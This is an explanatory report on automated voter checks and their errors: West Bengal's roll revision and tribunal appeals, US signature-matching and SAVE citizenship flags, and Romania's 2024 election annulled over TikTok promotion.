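Election officials appealed against 1.6 million voters whom a judicial officer had kept, but these voters stayed on the roll in the meantime and could vote in April. Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* describes the case of Hasana Bibi Molla, who had voted in four assembly elections before the software flagged a spelling mismatch in January. A judicial officer cleared her in March. On 17 April she found out that the state's Chief Electoral Officer was challenging her inclusion, and on 29 April she voted. Since September, her family has been unable to follow the case on the Commission's website. In November the site began to show a message that nobody had provided a mobile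 number "while filing the appeal", although she was not the one who had filed it.

The Commission thus accepted the risk that an ineligible person might vote while officials were appealing, but not while a removed voter was appealing. It could have kept both groups on the roll until a tribunal ruled. That would have allowed an unknown number of ineligible votes, and the judicial officers had at least examined the removed voters' cases and found against them.

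Another group never received such a finding. Bhattacharya and Mitra report in *'Can't appeal, can't vote'* that, by their sources' estimate, over 25,000 people are still "under adjudication" because judicial officers never properly completed their cases. In one polling area of Samserganj, 590 of 949 voters have this status. They cannot vote, and they cannot appeal because nobody has removed them from the roll. Monti Khatun, a schoolteacher, worked as a polling official in April but could not vote herself. The flag has kept these people from voting without any completed human decision against them, which comes close to a solely automated decision, although the procedure called for a hearing and a judge.

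The Supreme Court indicated on 13 April that courts might have to intervene in a result if the exclusions were large and the winning margin narrow. Removals averaged about 9,200 per constituency, more than the margin in Farakka or in Samserganj, where the winner led by about 7,000. But they were unevenly spread, and nobody knows how many of the removed people were eligible or how they would have voted. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let the 2005 result stand partly because it saw no sign that the voting machines had failed. In West Bengal the tribunals have already found errors, but they have decided too few cases to show whether wrongful removals changed the result in any seat.

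### Who filed the 3.8 million appeals

Accounts of who filed the appeals conflict. Chatterjee, in *West Bengal SIR*, attributes all 3.8 million to removed voters. Jain (2026), in *West Bengal SIR*, reports that lawyers told the Supreme Court in August that 80% of the appeals challenged a voter's inclusion. The Commission's affidavit of October 2026 gives 2.22 million appeals by removed voters (58%) and 1.61 million against voters whom judicial officers had kept on the rolls (42%).

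The affidavit is the most credible of the three. Judicial officers removed only 2.7 million people, who could hardly have filed 3.8 million appeals. The 80% figure would leave about 760,000 appeals by removed voters, but the Civic Research Group, a research collective in Kolkata, found 1.92 million by looking up individual voters on the Commission's website. The Siasat Daily reports that the group could check 87% of the removed voters and that 82% of those had an appeal on record. If 82% of everyone removed appealed, that would be 2.21 million people, almost exactly the Commission's number.

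The Commission also stated in the affidavit that officers of the state's Chief Electoral Officer had filed the other 1.61 million appeals under their own legal powers, and that the matter had not come before the Commission. It did not name anyone who had authorised the appeals. According to Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals*, counsel for a petitioner argues that the Chief Electoral Officer had no power to bring them. An unnamed senior official of the Commission called the appeals "just a technicality".

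The question has divided the Commission itself. According to The Indian Express' *14 times in 10 months, two Election Commissioners objected on record*, two of the three Election Commissioners, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, put at least 14 objections on record to steps they said others had taken without their knowledge. Sandhu asked who had authorised the appeals. Business Standard's *Dissent claims roil ECI as Opposition demands CEC Gyanesh Kumar's arrest* reports that the Commission maintains its final decisions were unanimous and that differing views are normal. Neither man has publicly discussed the objections.

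They also objected to the software. In Goa, officials with legal authority over the roll had verified 97 voters but could not add them because the program did not record the change, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Invisible hand’*.

### What the success rate can and cannot show

Chatterjee reports official figures showing that 82,782 appeals had been decided by 7 August. Of these, 75,443 (91%) ended with the voter on the roll and 7,339 with the voter off it. In November, a lawyer for petitioners said that 93% of decisions had favoured removed voters. Many people have taken such numbers to mean that nine in ten removals were wrong.

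The official figure probably combines appeals by officials with appeals by removed voters. By the Civic Research Group's count, tribunals had disposed of 81,242 of the officials' appeals, according to Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea*, and had decided 37,272 appeals by removed voters by 28 September. Scaling up the second number to account for voters the group could not check gives about 43,000. Together that makes about 124,000, close to the official total of 126,194 for late September. If the official figure does combine the two, removed voters brought only about a third of the decided appeals, and many of the "inclusions" may be people like Hasana Bibi Molla who stayed on the roll.

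Even then, most removed voters who got a ruling seem to have won. If they also brought a third of the appeals decided by August, their success rate would be between about 74% (if all 7,339 exclusions were theirs) and 100% (if none were).

None of these rates is a safe guide to the appeals still waiting. Tribunals have decided about 2% of removed voters' appeals, and they did not choose them at random. Hooghly district accounts for 56% of the decisions. Murshidabad has the most appeals but only 275 decisions, and 31 constituencies have no decisions. The tribunals may have started with the clearest errors, or the judges hearing Hooghly's cases may be more lenient. The Civic Research Group itself warns against using the rate as a forecast.

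The tribunals could estimate the share of wrongful removals to within about four percentage points by drawing 600 appeals at random from the whole state and deciding those first. Auditors use random samples in a similar way when they check a vote count against paper ballots.

### The case for clean rolls and the Bihar judgment

The Commission says it is removing dead, duplicate and ineligible voters, including illegal immigrants. Some of the best evidence for its concern about duplicates comes from one of its critics, The Reporters' Collective, which found more than 1.4 million suspicious or duplicate entries on Bihar's final roll. The Commission had revised that roll without its duplicate-finding software. A revision that relies only on local officials can evidently leave many doubtful entries in place.

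West Bengal's population figures also lend the Commission some support. In October 2025 the state had 76.6 million registered voters, about 74 for every 100 residents, compared with 67 nationally at the 2024 general election. The draft roll left out 5.8 million dead, moved, absent and duplicate voters, which lowered the ratio to 68. The roll of 28 February had 62 voters per 100 residents without the six million under adjudication, or about 65 with the 3.3 million of them whom judicial officers later kept. These ratios rely on a population projection, and the share of adults varies by state, but they suggest that the old roll was too long and that the new one may be slightly too short. The removals amounted to 11.6% of West Bengal's electorate, the third-highest rate among nine states, after Gujarat and Chhattisgarh.

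On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the revision in Bihar. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise*, the judges relied on a statutory provision that lets the Commission order a special revision at any time, for recorded reasons and in the manner it thinks fit. They accepted that making the rolls accurate is a legitimate aim. Opponents had argued that the law presumes people already on the roll to be citizens. The Court replied that this presumption can be rebutted, so the Commission may ask for evidence.

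To decide whether the burden on voters was proportionate, the judges looked at how the Commission had carried out the revision, including the safeguards that the Court itself had ordered during the process. They held that the usual protections against removal (notice, inquiry, a hearing and a reasoned decision) had survived in substance. They also ruled that, for people removed as non-citizens, the authority responsible for citizenship must decide before the next assembly or local election, whichever comes first, and that anyone it finds to be a citizen must be put back on the roll.

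The judgment's reasoning is hard to apply to West Bengal because it depends on how safeguards worked in Bihar, which had no "logical discrepancy" category. In West Bengal, officers signed thousands of notices a day, and appeals opened after the roll had closed.

On 28 October 2026, during a case about the revision in Delhi, the Commission's lawyer argued that the judges had examined and upheld every step. Justice Joymalya Bagchi answered that the Court had allowed the "logical discrepancy" category in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement and had not ruled on its legality, as Roy reports in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*. West Bengal had already held a state election under that arrangement.

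### The orders of November 2026

On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear removed voters' appeals first and to defer appeals against voters on the roll. Bagchi had given the reason in August, when he said that including someone affects no individual right but excluding someone takes away their vote. The court also told the Commission to set up more tribunals.

Up to late September, the tribunals together had decided about 780 appeals a day. At that pace, deciding all the pending cases would take almost 13 years, and deciding the removed voters' appeals alone would take about seven and a half. Without many more judges, most of the removed voters would still wait through several elections under the new order of priority.

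The Commission responded by raising the tribunal judges' pay and telling registration officers to act on decisions that judicial officers had made but not signed, according to a Bengali-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). This could resolve the cases of some people still "under adjudication". The Commission also told officers not to act on a new registration from anyone with a pending appeal until the tribunal rules, so a removed voter who has appealed cannot get back onto the roll by applying again.

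After some voters challenged their removal, police also went door to door checking their papers. The state government said the checks covered only birth certificates. The Calcutta High Court halted them, and Hindustan Times' *Calcutta HC extends stay on police verification of delisted voters’ papers* reports that on 1 December the court extended the halt to 7 December.

The Court had prioritized appeals from Kolkata, where more than 200,000 removed voters were waiting and a municipal election was approaching. On 30 November it barred the state from calling that election until the High Court rules on a dispute over ward boundaries, and it gave the High Court six weeks to do so (Saxena, 2026, *Kolkata Municipal Corporation Polls Put On Hold*). The delay helps the appellants, but at their earlier pace the tribunals would decide only about 33,000 cases in those six weeks.

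Petitioners have asked the Court to let people vote in the municipal elections if their appeals to the tribunals are still pending then, which would reverse the default that applied in April. The Court also plans to hear opposition leaders' challenges to the whole revision on 9 December. The leaders want the Commission to answer 48 written questions under oath, including who authorised the revision and who changed its registration software, according to Business Standard's *SC to hear on Dec 9 pleas alleging irregularities in SIR*.

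## Signature-checking software and citizenship checks in United States elections

Election offices in the United States use software to compare records, as West Bengal did when a difference in spelling was enough to send a voter to a hearing. Counties check whether the signature on a mail ballot's envelope belongs to the voter, and 26 states have checked whether people on their voter rolls are citizens. In Nevada, the signature software may approve a ballot, but only people may reject one. Texas cancelled the registrations of voters whose citizenship was flagged unless they answered a letter within 30 days.

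### How the software scores a signature

People who vote by mail sign the outside of the return envelope, and the county compares that signature with those it has on file. Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, bought a machine for this in 2020, when the pandemic sharply increased mail voting. FindLaw's *Law v. Whitmer* (2020) describes how the machine worked, in findings from a lawsuit in which Republican candidates for presidential elector contested Joe Biden's win in the state.

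The machine, called Agilis, photographs each envelope, weighs it to check that it holds only one ballot, and reads its barcode. Software then compares the signature with one from the voter's registration file and gives it a score from 1 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the ballot goes on to counting, and otherwise a person looks at it.

Clark County set the threshold at 40 after running its own tests. The machine's default is 50, but its seller, Runbeck, does not recommend any particular setting. The threshold is only a cut-off, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance that the signature is genuine. Jeff Ellington of Runbeck testified that any setting between 15 and 85 would give much the same results. If he is right, few signatures score in that range, and the choice of 40 mattered less than it seems.

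The quality of the reference signatures mattered more. In November 2020 the machine accepted only about 30% of signatures, because many of the reference signatures were low-resolution images from the Department of Motor Vehicles in which the software could not recognise a signature. By 2024 the share was 20% to 25%, as Hill (2024) reports in *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?* Voters can make acceptance more likely by sending the county a new signature.

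### The machine may accept, but only people may reject

In 2020, when the machine did not accept a signature, an election worker compared it on a screen with the reference signature. Doubtful cases were then checked against every signature the county held for that voter, and after that went to the head of the election office. State law allowed a rejection only if at least two employees agreed that the signature differed from those on file in "multiple, significant and obvious respects". The county now gives these envelopes to two people from different parties, according to KTNV's *Clark County registrar*.

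The first three rows of this table follow from the court's percentages for the November 2020 election, and the rest are its own counts.

| Stage in Clark County, November 2020 | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Mail ballots received | about 455,000 |
| Signature accepted by the machine | about 136,000 |
| Signature sent to people | about 318,000 |
| Rejected at first by people as a mismatch | 6,864 |
| Confirmed afterwards by the voter | 5,506 |
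| Finally rejected as a mismatch | 1,358 |

People accepted about 98% of the signatures that the machine sent to them for review, so a low score was very weak evidence that someone else had signed. If Nevada had let the machine reject ballots on its own, more than 300,000 voters would have had to confirm their signatures.

Washoe County, which did not use the machine that year, found mismatches on 1.53% of its mail ballots, compared with 1.51% in Clark County. The machine seems to have made little difference to how many voters had to prove who they were. The comparison is less informative about forgeries. A judge in an earlier case found no evidence that Clark County's setting had let a fraudulent ballot through, but a forgery good enough to pass would leave little evidence.

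Wrongly accepting a ballot is also harder to undo than wrongly rejecting one, because nobody can tell whose ballot it was once workers have separated it from its envelope. In 2021 the Nevada Legislature required counties to test signature-checking devices before each election and to have people from different parties check at least 1% of the accepted signatures every day. Under *Nevada Regulations § 293.339*, clerks must choose the sample at random. Washoe County has adopted such software, and its *Automatic Signature Verification* explains that officials must stop using the equipment at once if the reviewers reject even one signature it accepted.

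The penalty is strict, but it depends on a small sample. If the software wrongly accepted ten signatures in a day, a 1% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. With a hundred wrong acceptances, the chance would be about 63%. The audit also leaves out the signatures that people reject.

Washoe County says it uses the software because it can process large volumes and applies one standard to every signature in the first review. Clark County's two machines can each process about 18,000 signatures an hour. In 2020 its machine spared workers about 136,000 comparisons, which would have taken roughly 1,100 hours at 30 seconds each. The consistency argument is weaker in Clark County, where people still judge most signatures.

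### Curing a rejected ballot

Election officials call it "curing" when a voter fixes a missing signature or confirms a doubtful one. In Nevada the clerk must contact the voter as soon as possible by mail, and also by telephone and electronically if the office has their contact details. The voter can then answer questions about the registration record, supply other personal data or show identification. The deadline is 5 p.m. on the sixth day after the election, and uncured ballots do not count.

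After the November 2026 election, Clark County asked nearly 4,800 voters to respond by 9 November, according to KTNV's *Clark County processing thousands of mail ballots*. Nevada also accepted ballots that voters had posted by Election Day and that arrived by 5 p.m. on 7 November. A voter whose ballot arrived just before that deadline had 48 hours to respond. That was too little time for a letter, so the county needed a working telephone number or email address to reach them. Even with those details, officials have had to ask voters not to dismiss these messages as spam.

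In 2024, Nevada voters corrected signature problems, including missing signatures, on more than 23,000 ballots and left about 9,000 uncorrected, as Solis (2024) reports in *9,000 Nevada ballots went uncounted this year due to signature issues*. Voters corrected 96% of the problem ballots in Nye County, 85% in Washoe and 66% in Clark, although all three counties follow the same state law. The uncorrected ballots were too few to affect the state's presidential race, but nine votes decided a city council race in North Las Vegas, according to ABC News' *Rise in mail voting comes with price*.

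Much depends on this last step in Maricopa County, Arizona, where people review every signature and software only displays the signatures side by side. ABC15's *Why more Maricopa County mail ballots were rejected compared to 2022* (2026) gives the county's figures.

| Maricopa County | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots flagged over signatures | 18,510 | 18,151 |
| Cured and counted | 15,411 (83%) | 11,047 (61%) |
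| Rejected | 1,800 | 6,089 |

The number of flags hardly changed, but rejections more than tripled. The figures do not account for over 1,000 flagged ballots in each year. The county recorder, Justin Heap, had introduced a system in which two people from different parties look at each signature without seeing the voter's party, and a second pair reviews it unless both accept it. His office finished checking by 1 p.m. on the day after the election, which had previously taken three to five days. He said that officials should always have rejected signatures they could not match. The chair of the county's board of supervisors, Kate Brophy McGee, said she still had no clear explanation for the increase in rejections.

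North Carolina tightened its mail-ballot rules shortly before the 2026 midterms. Officials must now reject ballots that voters did not seal properly, and those voters have to start again. The advocacy group Common Cause estimated that officials were rejecting about 3% of mail ballots, twice the 2022 rate, according to WFAE's *Gov. Stein encourages in-person voting, citing 'rejection rate' for mail-in ballots* (2026). The group's data came from 27 counties and did not separate the effect of the new rules from other causes. A federal judge declined to block the rules, reasoning that signing and sealing an envelope is hardly a burden.

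### Whose ballots officials reject

Nobody knows how many of the signatures that stayed rejected were genuine, because the voters did not confirm them in time. In Clark County in 2020, voters confirmed 80% of the signatures that were initially rejected, which suggests that most initial rejections were mistakes. The voters who did not respond may have been less likely to have signed, or just harder to reach.

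Bernhard (2018), in *Physical Cryptographic Signatures for Absentee Ballots*, writes that a federal court intervened in Gwinnett County, Georgia, where officials had rejected Asian-American voters' ballots at significantly higher rates than those of other voters. He adds that signature rejection rates can differ by several percentage points within one state because local rules and training differ.

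In Nevada in 2024, 56% of the uncured ballots came from voters outside the two main parties, who make up about 44% of the state's electorate based on the shares in KTNV's *Abortion, voter ID to be decided by Nevada voters*. Parties may help their own supporters cure ballots, and unaffiliated voters may more often have only a poor signature image on file or may vote by mail at a different rate. The totals cannot separate these explanations.

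From 2028, Nevadans who vote by mail must also write an identification number on the envelope, such as the last four digits of a driving licence or Social Security number. Voters approved this constitutional change in November 2026. Software can compare digits more reliably than handwriting, but a voter who writes the correct number from one document could still fail the check if the county has only the number from the other.

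### A benefits database becomes a citizenship check

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, is a federal database that agencies have used for about 40 years to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. It is separate from the SAVE Act, a bill on proof of citizenship. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked the database to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls. An official said building the tool took two weeks, according to The New Republic's *New DHS Tool to Check Voters' Citizenship Status Is Already a Mess*.

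ProPublica reports that the Social Security records are often out of date for people who became citizens after immigrating. Someone who got a Social Security number as a foreign worker and later naturalised may still be listed as a foreigner. As in the German census case, offices collected the data for one purpose and then used it for another.

Alabama had already made a similar mistake with other federal data. In 2024, it inactivated 3,251 registrations after comparing its roll with a list of people to whom the department had issued non-citizen identification numbers. The state later acknowledged that at least 2,074 of them were eligible, according to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*.

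Texas ran its roll of 18 million voters through the new SAVE in 2025, and the system flagged 2,724 of them. State law required county officials to write to these voters, and the Texas Secretary of State announced that the counties would cancel the registration of anyone who did not answer within 30 days. Voters whose registration was cancelled could restore it immediately by showing proof of citizenship at an election office or a polling place. This was much faster than going through West Bengal's tribunals, but it helped only people who had their papers with them.

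Texas Public Radio reports in *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) that about 20% of the 2,724 turned out to be citizens, and that the counties reinstated them. The true share could be higher, because some people who never answered a letter may also be citizens. The state referred 117 people for investigation of possible illegal voting.

Local checks found more errors in some places. The Texas Tribune, working with ProPublica, found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 Texas counties, including all three people flagged in Duval County. In Boone County, Missouri, more than half of the 74 voters the system flagged were citizens. The same investigation found cases that support using such a tool, in which officials had registered people who marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens.

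In Nevada, the department first suggested that nearly 16,000 non-citizens might be on the voter roll, then gave the state a list of 185 names. The secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, said in KTNV's *Nevada secretary of state says elections will happen as usual* that the list lacked the detail needed to investigate the names fully. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Thwarted in Hunt for Rare Noncitizen Voters as Midterms Near* later reported that all 185 were citizens.

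### Why a small error rate can produce mostly wrong flags

When software searches a large roll for something rare, even a tiny error rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has 18 million registered voters and that 1,800 of them are non-citizens. The software flags all 1,800, and by mistake it also flags 0.1% of the citizens, which is about 18,000 people. The share of flags that are right is then:

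**1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 18,000) ≈ 9%**

The software classified 99.9% of citizens correctly, but ten of every eleven people it flagged are citizens. The next table uses the same invented state and changes only the rate at which the software wrongly flags citizens.

| Citizens wrongly flagged | Number of people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,800 | 50% |
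| 0.001% | 180 | 91% |

SAVE wrongly flagged a smaller share of voters in Texas than the first row shows. It flagged 0.015% of voters, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than that. Counties reinstated citizens amounting to about 0.003% of the roll, so at least one flag in five was wrong, which is too many for an office to treat a flag as proof.

SAVE's official accuracy figures measure how often agency staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, not how often the system wrongly flags voters. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99% to 97%, and that measured accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. If SAVE had wrongly flagged 2% of the 65 million voters that states checked, it would have produced 1.3 million flags, but it produced 28,635. The groups suing over the system said the government had not published an error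 rate for these searches.

Officials can also base political claims on flags that no one has checked. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, spoke of several thousand non-citizens on the rolls. The department declined to tell NPR whether these were confirmed cases or only potential ones.

Officials who support SAVE point out that it can check millions of names quickly and that states can use it for free. The federal government told the Supreme Court that blocking it would make ineligible voters harder to find and reduce public confidence in elections. These are reasons to search a voter roll with software, but they do not require cancelling a registration when a letter goes unanswered. Texas could have kept each flagged voter registered until an official had looked for evidence of naturalisation,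 much as Nevada requires people to look at a signature before contacting the voter.

### The courts and the 2026 midterms

In June 2026 federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded SAVE, finding that its pooling and disclosure of personal data broke privacy, Social Security and administrative law. On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend her order while the case continues. Federal law bars most states from removing voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election. The majority acknowledged that this limited the effect of its decision, but said officials could still use SAVE to investigate individual voters. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, wrote that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised citizens.

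Three days later, another judge stopped the administration from requiring states to use SAVE in order to receive some emergency-management grants, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). States could therefore still choose whether to use the system.

In March, President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to compile lists of adult citizens in each state, drawing on SAVE, and to stop the Postal Service from delivering mail ballots to people not on an approved list. Under such a rule, a citizen whom the database missed would not get a mail ballot, so the signature check and its cure procedure could not help. The Supreme Court let the order proceed in August on technical grounds. Aguilar said it was too late to change Nevada's procedures for November, and federal officials were still working on the lists in late September.

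With the midterms over, states can again remove voters in bulk. The Supreme Court scheduled arguments for December 2026 on the scope of the ban on such removals in the 90 days before a federal election. Republican state officials say the ban should not protect non-citizens, who were never entitled to register. If the Court agrees, Texas could send a notice 30 days before an election, and the deadline to respond would fall on polling day. A citizen who missed the letter would have to bring proof of citizenship to the polling place to vote.

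## Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024

On 6 December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election twelve days after its first round. More than nine million people had cast valid ballots, and the Court had confirmed the first-round result four days earlier. The judges found that one candidate's campaign had exploited social media algorithms and broken campaign law, so that voters had not formed their choice freely. Unlike the cases in West Bengal and Texas, this one did not concern how software treated individual voters.

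### From the first round to the rerun

Romanians elect their president directly, with a second round between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first with 22.9% of the vote. He had polled negligibly and taken part in no televised debates, but his TikTok promotion drew millions of views in the final days, as Bianca Selejan-Gutan recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024). Elena Lasconi of the centre-right party USR came second with 19.2%, only 2,740 votes ahead of the Social Democrat Marcel Ciolacu.

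Two candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result. The judges ordered a recount, then confirmed the first round on 2 December. The Supreme Council of National Defence had by then met to discuss intelligence reports on the campaign. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the council announced that cyberattacks had aimed to influence the election. The council also said that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure without labelling him as a candidate, which electoral rules required.

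President Klaus Iohannis declassified the reports on 4 December. New complaints reached the Constitutional Court. On the evening of 5 December, it announced that the deadline for challenging the first round had passed and that it would consider the complaints only after the second round. The next day the judges took up the matter on their own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election. The second round was two days away, and Romanians abroad had already started voting in it.

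The rerun took place on 4 and 18 May 2025. Electoral officials had rejected Georgescu's new candidacy, and the Constitutional Court upheld the rejection in March, so his supporters could not vote for him in the rerun. Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, won the second round with 53.6% against George Simion, the leader of the far-right party AUR.

### How a feed selects a candidate's videos

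TikTok's recommendation algorithm influences what people watch far more than other social media algorithms do, according to *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). An algorithm of this kind estimates how likely each user is to finish, like, share or comment on each available video. It combines these estimates into a score and shows the user the highest-scoring videos. Engineers choose the signals and how much each one counts, but nobody at the company picks a particular video for a particular person.

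The estimates depend partly on how earlier viewers responded, so anyone who can fake responses can influence what others see. Suppose a platform shows each new video to 1,000 people. Whenever the number of comments reaches 5% of the audience, it shows the video to an audience ten times as large. Only 3% of real viewers comment on one candidate's video.

| Audience | Comments from real viewers | Comments required | Fake comments needed |
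|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Without help, the video stops after 1,000 viewers, but with 2,220 fake comments it reaches a million. Real platforms use many more signals and try to discount fake accounts, so manipulation is harder in practice. But the million viewers in the example are real people, and some may sincerely come to support the candidate. After the election, nobody can easily tell which votes came from manipulation and which the candidate would have won anyway.

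Paying influencers to praise a candidate can also raise a video's score without any fake accounts, because their audiences respond sincerely. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes preliminary evidence that Georgescu's promoters combined fake engagement with paid influencers. A coordinated network generated fake engagement that triggered TikTok's search recommendations, and at least one undisclosed campaign used small influencers to promote an "ideal candidate" without naming him. Promoters also used livestream gifts, which viewers buy with virtual coins and send to broadcasters, to amplify political content.

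### What investigators established and what they alleged

The strongest evidence concerns money and labels. Georgescu reported campaign spending of zero lei, and promotional videos for him lacked the labels that electoral law requires. The declassified reports traced some payments. Alina Carrozzini writes in Verfassungsblog's *Shooting Democracy in the Foot?* (2024) that TikTok confirmed that a Romanian user, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu. A South African firm had offered influencers €1,000 to spread his content. These payments show that promoting Georgescu cost money, but they do not prove that he arranged them. President Dan said in Știrile ProTV's *Nicuşor Dan, despre raportul privind anularea alegerilor* that investigators were still tracing the money in November 2026.

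There is also good evidence of fake accounts. TikTok reported in 2025 that a network of 27,217 accounts, working through a seller of fake engagement, had tried to promote Georgescu and AUR with mass comments, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok dates the network to December 2024, after the first round, though that may only be when it found the accounts. Either way, the figure does not show how much of their activity reached people before they voted.

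Russia's role is less clear. Selejan-Gutan notes that the declassified reports pointed to interference by a foreign state, but Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that they contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference or credible links between Georgescu and Russia. A reader's comment under Selejan-Gutan's article quotes a New York Times report citing Romanian journalists, who found that a centrist party initially paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu, possibly to take votes from another far-right candidate.

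In September 2025, the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, called Georgescu "the beneficiary of Russia's hybrid war actions" (Marica, 2025, *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*), referring to cyberattacks, disinformation and aggressive online promotion. He also charged Georgescu with complicity in an attempted coup, which Georgescu denies. That charge concerns a meeting held the day after the annulment, so even a conviction would not establish who ran the TikTok campaign.

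On 27 November 2026 Dan said that Russian influence was not the Court's reason for annulling the election, although he considers the evidence of such influence very strong, according to HotNews.ro's *Nicușor Dan*. He has promised a full report since his election, but by early December 2026 he had changed or abandoned at least six deadlines for it, according to *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026).

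### The Court's argument about free choice

The Constitutional Court of Romania began its reasoning in *Hotărârea nr. 32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) with the constitutional rule that sovereignty belongs to the people, who exercise it through free, periodic and fair elections and through referendums. From this it derived a duty of the state to prevent unjustified interference in elections, including by organised disinformation campaigns, and to help voters understand how election campaigns use digital technology.

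The judges held that voters' freedom to form an opinion includes a right to obtain correct information about candidates from all sources and protection against undue influence on their vote through unlawful and disproportionate acts. They found that the campaign had violated this freedom by promoting one candidate aggressively, evading electoral law and abusing the platforms' algorithms. In their view, the missing labels made the manipulation "all the more evident", and the candidate's declared budget of zero was plainly inconsistent with the size of his campaign.

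The judges also found that the campaign had harmed the other candidates' equal chances, because one candidate's exposure had reduced the others' in direct proportion. This would follow if political videos took up a fixed share of everyone's feed, but Georgescu's videos may just as well have replaced videos on other subjects, such as cooking.

In 2009 the German judges required that citizens be able to check how officials count their votes. The Romanian judges extended that protection to an earlier stage, when people decide how to vote. That stage is much harder to check. A hand count of paper ballots can show that a machine's total is wrong, but there is no record of how Romanians would have voted if they had not seen the videos.

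### Did the judges take the decision from the voters?

TikTok's software influenced what people saw, but they chose for themselves how to vote, and nine judges then cancelled their votes. Critics object that this moved the final decision from the electorate to a court, on thin evidence. The judges took up the case and ruled on the same day, relying on intelligence reports published two days earlier. Dan, who defends the annulment, acknowledges that nobody had analysed the use of social media as a whole, or could have done so in 24 hours. HotNews.ro reports that his office has said the Court's evidence was incomplete at the time.

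The judges did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu would have missed the second round if about 351,000 of his voters, one in six, had stayed at home. The campaign could conceivably have had an effect that large, given how quickly he rose from almost nothing in the polls. Second and third place were so close that a shift of 2,740 votes could have changed who faced him.

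Politicians reacted largely according to their interests. Lasconi, who lost her place in the second round, called the ruling "illegal and illegitimate". Ciolacu, who had narrowly missed the second round, called the ruling the only correct solution once the reports were public.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out general standards in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The Commission declined to judge the Romanian facts, but the table compares the report's main conditions with what happened.

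| Venice Commission's condition | Romania in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Courts annul only as a last resort, if irregularities may have affected the outcome | The judges found that irregularities had distorted the vote, but did not explain how they affected the ranking |
| Courts act on their own initiative, if at all, only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules | The judges relied on a general power to oversee the election |
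| Affected candidates can present evidence and arguments | Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations |
| Judges state the violations and evidence precisely and do not rely solely on classified intelligence | The judges relied on intelligence summaries that the president had declassified |

The Commission considers genuine and objective doubts about the result enough to annul an election, because requiring proof that irregularities changed the result would be too strict. In 2016, for instance, Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff because officials had passed early results to the media and mishandled postal votes, although it found no intentional fraud. But the Commission lists Romania among the countries whose laws appear to require a finding that irregularities more likely than not affected the result. Romania's Constitutional Court did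 not apply that test in its ruling of 6 December.

The Commission also warns against treating success on social media as a violation in itself. It doubts that the content of a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, since free expression protects most political statements, but serious breaches of the rules on campaign money and transparency could. By this standard, the undeclared spending and missing labels were better grounds for annulling the election than the claim that TikTok's algorithm had favoured Georgescu.

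Carrozzini argues that the Court needed to intervene, because voters cannot make an informed choice when a candidate hides who pays for his campaign, and because annulling the election after a Georgescu victory would have provoked even wider opposition. But she criticises how the Court intervened. Romanian law lets candidates request an annulment within three days after voting closes, and the judges did not explain why they could act without such a request. She also notes that the Court left the parliamentary election of 1 December in place, although the same intelligence reports described TikTok promotion of a party that had supported Georgescu, and that party won about 6% of the vote.

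The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH went further in *Venice Commission*, concluding that the annulment violated several of the Commission's standards and suggesting that the Constitutional Court review its decision. Georgescu had already taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected it without examining whether the annulment was justified, because the European Convention's right to free elections does not normally cover presidential elections.

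### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including to elections. The European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve relevant data on 5 December 2024 and opened formal proceedings against it twelve days later. According to Romania Insider's *EC opens proceedings against TikTok for election risks after Romanian presidential elections*, the Commission suspects that TikTok failed to manage the risks from its recommendation system and from coordinated or automated manipulation. The Commission is also examining TikTok's policies on paid political content and whether the company took enough account of Romania's language and regional conditions.

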